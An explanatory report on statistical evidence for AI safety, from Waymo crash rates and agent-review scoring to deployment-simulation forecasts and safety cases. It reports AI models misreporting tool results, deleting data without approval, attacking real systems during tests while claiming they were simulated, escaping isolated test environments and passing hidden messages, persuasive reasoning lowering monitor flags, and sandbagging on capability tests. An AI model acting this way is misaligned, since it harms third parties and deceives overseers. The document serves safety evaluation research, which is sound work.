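
By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo was running a commercial service while the cars drove those miles, so it got this evidence only after it had decided to release them.

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% less frequent. Based on the published figures, there were about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

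Most of the work is in making the human crash rate a fair comparison. Waymo's researchers use police records and mileage from the counties where its cars operate, and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary across a city. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of these to the police. That adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

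Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US, checked the result by another method in *Rise of the machines*. Rather than estimate how many crashes human drivers fail to report, they read descriptions of 736 incidents involving driverless cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval: 60% to 75%).

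The agreement between the two methods makes a large reporting error less likely. But both teams used Waymo's own published mileage and the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, so neither result fully independently confirms the other.

Nobody assigned trips at random to Waymo or to human drivers, so some of the difference may have other causes. The human group includes drunk drivers, and Waymo's researchers could not adjust for the time of day. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure however well the cars drove. The effects of these factors would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. The evidence supports the claim that Waymo's service, including its cars, software, remote staff and choice of roads, has fewer crashes than average local driving, but it doesn't show how much the software contributes.

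The result is also weak evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's record contained only one, human drivers would have had a 20% chance of doing at least as well. The result is also hard to generalize to other cities, roads or companies. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% higher than human drivers', but it was based on only two crashes. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Cruise, a rival that has since stopped driverless operation, had 41 crashes of the same kind, but it didn't publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

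### Why the statistics are weaker for AI agents

A self-driving car crash is easy to notice, the law requires companies to report it, and human drivers provide a baseline. Usage records for AI agents rarely have any of these advantages. They also tend to violate the rule of three's assumption that every session is an independent trial of the same system.

Updates reduce how much of the record applies to the current version. If the vendor has changed the purchasing agent's model four times, the current version may account for only 200,000 of the million clean sessions. Those sessions alone can't rule out a failure rate as high as 15 per million. The earlier sessions count as evidence only to the extent that the current version is at least as reliable as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a faulty repair can make software worse by any amount, and that only a long period of failure-free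 use afterwards restores confidence.

Clustering has a larger effect. The main danger might be a corrupted supplier catalogue, which would spoil every order on the day it arrives. If the million sessions took place over 250 working days, 4,000 a day, the vendor would then have 250 independent trials instead of a million. By the rule of three, failures could occur on up to 3/250, or 1.2%, of days. That is up to three bad days and 12,000 bad orders a year, compared with up to three bad orders if the sessions were independent.

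Users and reviewers change too. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) examines Zara, an agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews and scored each in nine categories, such as delays, sound quality and the structure of the conversation. One reviewer worked throughout, and a second joined in late May and scored about half of each batch from then on.

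The average score barely moved over the five months. But the second reviewer was much stricter, scoring the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. Zhang and Esposito treated each score as the sum of the agent's reliability at the time, the reviewer's severity and random noise. The change in the average between two batches is then

change in average = change in agent + change in mix of reviewers + noise

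Because both reviewers scored recordings from the same batches, the researchers could estimate how much more severe one was than the other and adjust for it. Between 9 May and 10 August, the agent's adjusted score rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the change of reviewers lowered the average by 0.34, so the unadjusted score rose by only 0.13 (the figures are rounded). Over the whole period, the adjusted score rose by 0.53.

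A single correction for strictness would not have been enough, because the second reviewer was far harsher about delays, agreed with the first about frozen video, and reported fewer critical failures. The method also assumes that the reviewers' standards did not drift together. If both had slowly become more lenient, the agent would have seemed to improve even if it hadn't.

Even the adjusted scores don't show what caused the improvement. The company released three new versions during the study, but the largest jump came around 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent release. Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether someone had changed a setting without logging it, the supplier had updated the model under the same name, or the applicants were different. The share of interviews for software jobs had risen from 17% to 27% between March and May.

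The April release was also hard to judge. Afterwards, the overall score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but critical failures also rose by 4.7 percentage points. A bug that overwrote recordings when an applicant reconnected may account for some of those failures, because reviewers see only the recording.

These unexplained movements limit how long an evaluation stays useful. Zhang and Esposito estimated that about five weeks after its last evaluation, the company could no longer tell whether a change as large as April's had occurred. They had only 14 batches of data, so the interval around that estimate is wide, from 1 to 21 weeks.

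### Do companies already measure what matters?

Companies that run AI agents hold much more data than any outside researcher, including automatically collected records (telemetry) of completed tasks, complaints, refunds and returning customers. One could argue that telemetry makes separate studies of alignment unnecessary, because companies lose money when their products fail customers and so have a strong reason to measure failures accurately.

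The argument is reasonable for failures that hurt the company. Frozen video, for example, annoys both applicants and the recruiter, and micro1's support records provide evidence about such problems. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about other technical issues, in line with the adjusted scores. These complaints are useful corroboration because they came from people who had no part in the scoring, but only some people who experience a failure complain, and their readiness to do so may change.

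But what telemetry measures depends on the goals of whoever deploys the system. None of the nine scoring categories was devoted to whether the agent assessed applicants fairly. Zhang and Esposito counted only one benefit of the reviews to the company, which was having fewer complaints to handle. The reviewers cost $7,806 a month, and in September there were 428 fewer complaints than expected from the earlier pattern, so each avoided complaint cost about $18. That is a sensible way to decide on a budget, but it leaves out the harm to applicants whom the agent wrongly marks down and who never find out.

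The purchasing agent's vendor might track completed orders, time saved and returns. If the agent ordered forty unwanted chairs and nobody sent them back, the vendor would count the order as a success. A vendor that charges per order would also earn as much from it as from an order the customer wanted.

Fixed measures can also miss problems that the company does care about. While micro1's engineers were working on an unreleased version of Zara, reviewers' overall impression of it fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10. The scores in the nine categories hardly changed, because the categories did not cover what the reviewers had noticed.

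Crash reporting for driverless cars is a better model. A federal order determines which crashes operators must report, and Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved. Its record therefore includes harm to pedestrians and cyclists who never chose to use the service. The equivalent for an AI purchasing agent would be to ask suppliers and the departments that receive the goods about any harm, as well as the manager who bought the software.

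### Designs that support attribution

The clearest evidence for an attribution claim comes from a randomised comparison, like the earlier one between the agent and the human buyers. Suppose the vendor randomly assigns half of its client companies to a new rule checker while the others keep the old one. An unannounced model change by the supplier would affect both groups, as would a busy season. If reviewers score orders from both groups without knowing which is which, their strictness can't favour either group.

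If the agent remembers earlier orders or staff adapt to it, the vendor should assign whole companies to groups instead of single sessions. Otherwise, one session could affect the next, which may be in the other group.

Such a comparison is also more reliable than a clean record when some failures go unnoticed. If staff notice half of the unwanted orders in each group, the ratio between the two rates is still correct. The ratio will be wrong if the new checker changes the share that staff notice. For example, a checker that produces clearer logs could double the number of reported failures while reducing the number of real ones.

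The main limit is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from a to b at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 (a + b) / (a − b)²

sessions, if they are independent. Detecting a fall from 2 per 10,000 to 1 per 10,000 takes about 235,000 sessions in each group. From 2 per million to 1 per million, it takes 23.5 million, and clustering increases both numbers. A trial can therefore show that an architecture reduces common mistakes long before it can show anything about disasters.

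In a staged release, the vendor gives the new version to a few clients first and extends it to others if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a fault. One that affects one session in 1,000 would cause about 10 failures in a first stage of 10,000 sessions, compared with about 1,000 in a full release covering a million. But 10,000 sessions without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. If the vendor starts with its most careful clients, it is also hard to tell whether the new version or the clients' care prevented failures. If the vendor chooses the order at random, it can compare the clients who have the new version with those still waiting, with almost no extra work.

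This works only for parts that the vendor can switch on for some clients and not others. Zhang and Esposito point out that micro1 could not have measured the value of its reviews by introducing them for one group of applicants at a time, because all applicants use the same agent and any repair to it affects them all. They recommend varying the amount of reviewing over time and recording which finding led to each change in the software.

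Researchers can use incident reports to compare failure rates when they know how many opportunities for failure there were. Twelve unwanted orders could mean 12 per million sessions at one vendor and 12 per thousand at another. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require mileage figures by month and location, and to use the same injury scale for driverless cars as for human drivers. Vendors of AI agents could publish the number of sessions each month for each model version, type of task and level of permission. Researchers would still have to match the groups carefully, as Waymo's researchers did, because the groups would not be randomly assigned. But they could pool reports from many vendors, which may be the only practical way to compare rates of failures that are too rare to measure in any one vendor's trial.

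## Checking pre-release tests against what happened later

Field data arrive only after release, so until then a company has to rely on its tests. The tests help only if their results predict how the system will behave in use. Psychologists call this property predictive validity. A hiring test has it if applicants who score well later do the job well.

A test can look relevant and still predict behaviour poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared how language models described themselves with how they behaved. Broad personality questionnaires poorly predicted what a model did on a particular task. Questions about the specific behaviour predicted it better under some conditions, but models that expressed strong intentions to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers on an indirect test.

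The most direct check is to write down a forecast before release and compare it with what happens.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the company plans to give its purchasing agent a new model. Engineers replay 6,000 old requests with the new version, forecast how many failures it will have over the next 6,000 real requests, and later count the actual failures.

| Failure | Old version, observed | New version, forecast | New version, observed |
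|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Wrong item | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Purchase split to stay under a limit | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Order that nobody requested | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Earlier order cancelled without permission | not tracked | no forecast | 5 |

The simplest score is the factor by which the forecast and the outcome differ:

error = max(forecast / observed, observed / forecast)

For the first four rows combined, the engineers forecast 24 failures and observed 33, an error of about 1.4×. That total does not show the 12× error for orders that nobody requested. Adding half a failure to each count keeps the error finite when either count is zero.

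A forecast with the wrong rates can still be useful if it gets the ranking right. A company choosing between two models mainly needs to know which will fail less often, and before an update it may be enough to know which failures will become more common. Here the engineers correctly forecast fewer wrong quantities, but they also forecast fewer unrequested orders, and those actually tripled.

The fourfold rise in split purchases was a false alarm. A false alarm may lead a company to delay a good release or ignore the next warning. Cancelled orders were a missed category. Nobody forecast them, so they don't affect the average error. Someone therefore has to search the outcomes for new kinds of failure and report them separately.

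### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested forecasts of this kind at OpenAI. Their method, deployment simulation, reuses conversations that people have already had with an older model:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations, stripped of identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
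2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A fixed grading procedure counts the known kinds, and the resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same procedure to the new model's real replies.

They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false reports of finished work. The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three hypotheses:

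- The simulation would forecast more accurately than the assumption that the previous model's rates would continue.
- It would also forecast more accurately than OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and observed rates across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The median error was 1.5×, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

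The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. On the published GPT-5.4 figures, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88, but forecasting no change at all gives about 0.87. The individual forecasts are more informative. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
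|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of false tool results almost exactly. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast.

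To test the first two hypotheses, Williams and colleagues used a score based on how probable each forecast made the actual outcome:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of failures in N replies. Lower scores are better. Common failures have more weight, so a 2.5× error on fabricated facts worsened the simulation's score more than a 21× error on calculator hacking. The simulation beat the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours but did worse on average, so the result did not support the first hypothesis. Leaving out only fabricated facts would have given the simulation the better average.

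The second result depends on which version of the forecasts is used. The researchers registered the first version on 6 March 2026, before release, and it did not significantly beat the forecasts from the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). In April, before looking at the outcomes, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which did beat them (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, they corrected a mistake that had weakened the challenging-prompts forecasts, which raised p to 0.047. Because of that late correction, they don't treat the result as confirmatory.

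The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than the challenging prompts did. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5× between releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where every model had passed every test prompt, so the results gave no basis for predicting a change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, which is still some evidence for the simulation, but from very few cases.

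### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users start asking for different things, or because the replay differs from the real service. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the traffic were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference came mainly from the replay. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from the GPT-5.2 period with its replies to conversations from the GPT-5.4 period.

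Changing traffic mattered less than the researchers had expected. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. The biggest errors came from the replay itself. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it. Traffic still matters, because misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from changes to the system prompt, but it still suggests that forecasters should use the most recent conversations available.

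Comparing one simulation with another can remove an error that affects both. The replay had also underestimated harassment by GPT-5.2, at 37.6 per 100,000 instead of 56.0. Comparing GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 with the real GPT-5.2 rate would have suggested a fall of about a third. Comparing it with the simulated GPT-5.2 rate suggests almost no change, which is closer to the actual rise of 13%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulated rates with each other in this way.

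Later forecasts show that such a check can easily fail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulation predicted more fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected a false alarm caused by the step that removes identifying details. By July, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the observed rates. It could have avoided this by keeping the old measurement procedure running alongside the new one.

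### Agents and their tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its next step depends on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with the company's coding agent, Codex.

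They gave the imitator the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw one real and one simulated continuation and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without this extra material. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the imitator and the judge against each other. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was lower, at 42%.

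OpenAI has reported one encouraging comparison between the simulation and real use. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' use showed increases of about the predicted size. However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees who were already using a near-final version of the model, so the prediction was not purely a forecast.

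### What a replay cannot detect

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Even fairly large replays contain few serious failures. In 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 severe cases for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those counts were large enough to rank the two models overall but too small to compare them on each kind of failure.

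The ChatGPT replays also cover only one reply at a time, so they don't show how a user would respond or where a long task would lead. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, old conversations will contain few requests for it. The sample left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

The audit for new misbehaviour has had only one real success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective audit showed that the simulation would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new, which is consistent with the third hypothesis. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the audit detects every kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times. Calculator hacking is weak evidence for this assumption because it is only one example, and a fairly common one.

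Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it can't reveal what the grader misses. If the grader never detects a certain kind of deception, both measured rates will be zero, and the forecast will look perfect.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that models had acted on real outside systems during tests. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases and noted OpenAI's recent disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case and revised the explanation of the first three.

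All four cases occurred in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As a result, actions that appeared to target an imaginary company targeted a real one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

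In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, which their written reasoning often stated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on that reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic calls its reasoning biased. When researchers showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding task, those copies were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. When they added clearer signs that the system was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to mention possible harm, but it did not stop until the evidence was unambiguous.

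Another model stopped its attack once it concluded that its surroundings were real. When researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so the original run had made the model look better than it was.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. It had already reported milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness, but had underestimated how severe they could be. None of its tests had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. The misbehaviour also occurred in runs that lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, so replaying single replies from ordinary chats would probably not have revealed it.

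The tests also gave no clear warning when Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5. One had extra training meant to improve its alignment, including tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle. The other scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now considers that a mistake.

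The incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 records, missed the fourth case. A wider search of 481 million found no others like it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident when given the model's reasoning, but about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. OpenAI's graders also read a model's reasoning when checking for misaligned behaviour, so a persuasive false explanation could lower both a forecast and the later count.

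Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The lower rate suggests an improvement but, as with Astra's simulated attacks, it is weaker evidence about real systems.

### A prediction study for the purchasing agent

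The company should make its forecast for the whole agent, with the rule checker and manager in place. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 6.8%. When instructions told the models when to ask for approval, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. A forecast based on tests without those instructions would have greatly exaggerated the difference between the two models.

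The engineers first replay the latest 6,000 requests with the current version, whose real record they already know. If the replay produces 15 unwanted orders where the real agent placed 30, they fix the replay before continuing. They then run the new version and, on 1 March, give an outside auditor the forecast, the definition of each failure, the grading instructions and the rule for judging the result. If they change the agent after that, they must repeat the replay and register a new forecast, because otherwise a successful fix would look like a false alarm.

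The new version goes live on 15 March. Counting starts a week later and continues for three months, which covers about 6,000 requests, and the auditors report on 30 June. They judge the orders without knowing the forecast. The forecast fails if any of these things happens:

- The total for the listed failures is more than twice the forecast or less than half of it.
- A listed failure occurs at least ten times and more than three times as often as forecast.
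- The auditors find at least five cases of a failure that the forecast did not list.
- A single order reaches an unlisted supplier.

With 24 failures forecast from the replay, the first condition is reasonably fair. If the replay matched real use perfectly and failures were independent, the two totals would differ by more than a factor of two only about 2% of the time. If the true rate were three times the replay's, the forecast would fail this condition about 96% of the time. The results in the table at the start of this section would meet the condition, with 33 failures against 24, but the forecast would still fail because of the 12 unrequested orders and the 5 cancellations.

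The company also needs a separate limit on actual harm. If the forecast was 200 unwanted orders and the agent placed 200, the forecast would be accurate, but the agent would be unfit for use. The registered plan should therefore state when the company will withdraw the new version early, and how the auditors will score the forecast if it does. To learn whether replays predict better than assuming no change, the company will need to repeat the study over several releases, including some in which failure rates change substantially.

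## Combining several kinds of evidence in one safety argument

The purchasing company now has a proof about its spending limits, a set of benchmark scores and six months of order records. Its directors have the broader question of whether the agent should keep buying supplies. They can bring this evidence together in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

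### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a common notation with four main parts. A claim states something about the system. Evidence is information that bears on a claim, such as a test result, a proof or a survey of experts. An argument explains why the evidence is good enough. A defeater is a statement that would undermine the evidence if true.

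It is easy to present evidence and leave out the argument that connects it to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for doing this with the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The purchasing agent's records need such an argument too, because six thousand past orders support a claim about future orders only if the requests, the suppliers and the model stay much the same.

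The engineers can replace a claim with one that is easier to support. For example, they can replace "no order reaches an unlisted supplier" with "the rule checker never passes such an order", but they then need a side-claim that every order goes through the checker. They can also divide a claim into subclaims, in which case they need a side-claim that the subclaims together are enough to support the original claim.

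### A safety case for the purchasing agent

The company's top claim is that the agent, with its current model, is safe enough to order routine supplies for the next six months. The engineers split this claim into four subclaims and add a side-claim that the four cover every serious danger.

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending stays within €60,000 a month, and no order goes to an unlisted supplier | A proof about the rule checker | It covers every possible series of orders | Staff also order by telephone |
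| At most 1% of routine requests lead to an unwanted order | The field record: 30 unwanted orders in 6,000 requests | Auditors checked real orders from the same staff | The vendor updates the model |
| At most 1% of hostile messages from suppliers lead to a bad order | A benchmark: 300 tasks with hidden instructions, none obeyed | Real attacks are too rare for the field record to measure | The model recognises the test, or attackers find a better trick |
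| Staff stop any unexpected failure before it costs €10,000 | Faulty orders planted in the live system, and shutdown drills | They measure people doing their normal work | Staff check less carefully as they come to trust the agent |
| These four claims cover every serious danger | A design review by finance, laboratory and security staff | They know the work and can spot what the designers missed | None of them knows about some danger |

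Each piece of evidence supports only its own claim. The proof, for example, doesn't show whether anyone needs forty chairs. The design review doesn't measure anything, but it is the evidence most likely to reveal a missing claim, such as one about the monthly budget, which the engineers left out of their first proof.

The company can respond to a defeater by showing that it is false, by changing the system or by narrowing the claim. For example, it could add telephone orders to the monthly total. It has already restricted the top claim to the present model, so an updated model would need a new case. It can't rule out that the model recognised the benchmark, so that defeater stays open and the directors must decide whether to accept it.

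### Five premises and three checks

The top claim rests on five premises: the four subclaims and the side-claim. Suppose each is 95% likely to be true. The chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 5 × 5%, so all five are true with a probability of at least

1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75%

If a company's safety case for an agent depends on five independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It could be as high as 95% if the premises are all true or all false together. A case built from five likely premises can therefore leave considerable doubt. To be sure of at least 95% for the whole case, the company would need about 99% for each premise. The agent may still be safe if a premise is false, but the case no longer shows that it is.

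Backup checks work the other way, because only one of them has to succeed. Suppose three reviewers each miss 1% of bad orders. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss

0.01³ = 0.000001

of the bad orders, or one in a million. Now suppose that all three read the same summary of each order, and that in 0.1% of bad orders the summary hides the fault. None of them can catch those. The share of bad orders that gets through is then

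0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand, a thousand times more than before. A fourth reviewer who reads the same summary would make almost no difference. One who reads the original request could.

The company can look for a shared blind spot by planting bad orders and counting how many get past all three reviewers. With 3,000 planted orders, independent reviewers would almost certainly let none through, while reviewers who share the blind spot would let about three through. The test works only if the planted orders include the kind of fault that the summary hides.

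A shared component contributed to a serious failure at OpenAI in July 2026. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. All of them could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents used it to exchange messages, which they left there as files, and to get onto the internet, where they broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. An analyst who treated the two kinds of isolation as independent would have badly underestimated the chance that both would fail.

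### When one layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption

Many architectures have layers that do different jobs, so one layer can't back up another. Engineers can still reason about the whole by giving each layer a contract, which states what the layer assumes and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. Two layers fit together when the guarantee of one implies the assumption of the next. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply this method to AI agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

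| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An authorised person made the request | The plan matches the request and breaks no policy | Rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours |
| Operational | The plan is sound | The robot acts only in conditions it has been certified for | Blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits speed in a dim corridor |
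| Functional | Conditions and limits are as certified | No collisions, and no excessive force | Stops when a resident steps into the corridor |

Reports of problems go in the opposite direction. If someone has moved the furniture in Room 18, the functional layer reports it, and the user layer may have to make a new plan.

The probability that all three guarantees hold is

Pr(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

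Here p_U is the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds, p_O|U is the probability that the operational layer's guarantee holds if the user layer's does, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional layer's guarantee holds if both of the others do. With invented values of 98%, 97% and 99%, the product is 94%. If the true value of p_O|U is 93%, the product is 90%, so overestimating one layer by four points overestimates the product by almost four points.

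If engineers know only each layer's overall success rate, they can use the bound p_U + p_O + p_F − 2, which is calculated the same way as the bound for the five premises. Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula that adds back the chance of two layers failing together. This formula gives an upper bound, not a lower bound as they present it, because it doesn't subtract the chance of all three failing at once.

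The purchasing agent has a similar chain. The program that reads suppliers' messages guarantees that each order record shows the full price. The checker assumes this and guarantees that spending stays within the limit. The program that sends orders assumes that the checker has approved each record and guarantees that the supplier receives exactly that order. If the first program reads "€19.500" as nineteen and a half euros, the checker's proof remains valid but its assumption is false, so the company has no guarantee about what it spends. The safety case therefore needs evidence for every connection as well as every part.

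Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent needs at least three layers because intent, surroundings and movement become checkable at different times. This is a convincing reason to check at each stage. But the claim about the number of layers is close to a definition, since they count a single component that checks at all three stages as containing the three layers. An agent that only sends orders also has no movement to control.

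Nobody can yet supply reliable numbers for the formula. Each of an agent's steps depends on earlier ones, so standard statistics for independent trials don't apply, and engineers must re-estimate every probability when the model changes. If the same language model runs several layers, one fault can affect them all. Such shared faults make the simple bound too pessimistic for a chain in which every layer has to work, but they would make an estimate for backup checks too optimistic.

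### Arguments from inability and from incentives

A safety case can rest on evidence about the model itself as well as on external constraints such as spending limits and approval steps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an inability argument, which holds that a system can't cause a given harm because it lacks the necessary capability. Researchers decide what level of skill the harm would require, test the model on tasks that require that level, and show that the model falls short.

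Such an argument doesn't depend on the model's aims, so it would hold even for a model with bad ones. But it fails if the model deliberately underperforms on the tests, and it no longer applies once a new model passes the threshold. For models that do have dangerous capabilities, Shah and colleagues propose a case based on attacks by a red team, a group that tries to defeat the safeguards. They acknowledge that researchers can measure how hard the safeguards are to get past but don't yet know how to convert this into an overall level of risk.

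An incentives argument is the claim that the training process rewards only the intended behaviour, so a model that has learned to score well must behave approximately as intended. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute work out such an argument in detail and call it an "asymptotic guarantee".

### The debate sketch

The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent is slightly better than people at the work, so the company can't reliably judge its answers. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

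Before that, the company trains the agent through debate. One copy of the model, the prover, breaks its answer to a question into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The debate then narrows from one disputed claim to a point simple enough for a simulated human judge to decide. Training rewards the copies according to the result. The company hopes this makes honesty the best strategy for both.

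The safety case has four key claims.

| Key claim | Evidence it would need | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play | A proof that such players can exist with realistic computing power, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the model isn't holding back | No known method can reliably show that the model isn't holding back |
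| Debaters who play their best give mostly correct answers | A proof that a short debate gives nearly the same result as an exhaustive one, and trial debates showing that judges are reliable | Evidence that small errors in the probabilities don't change the result |
| The error rate stays low during use | A check that training continues properly while the agent works | A substitute for settings where even a few errors would be disastrous |
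| An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and a calculation that the agent can't take that many | Assurance that separate runs can't coordinate |

A model could hold back by never trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce it. For example, it might avoid a strong counterargument so that people don't learn about it. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this, though they don't claim that any of them is ready. In one, researchers freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, its strategy probably had no obvious weakness.

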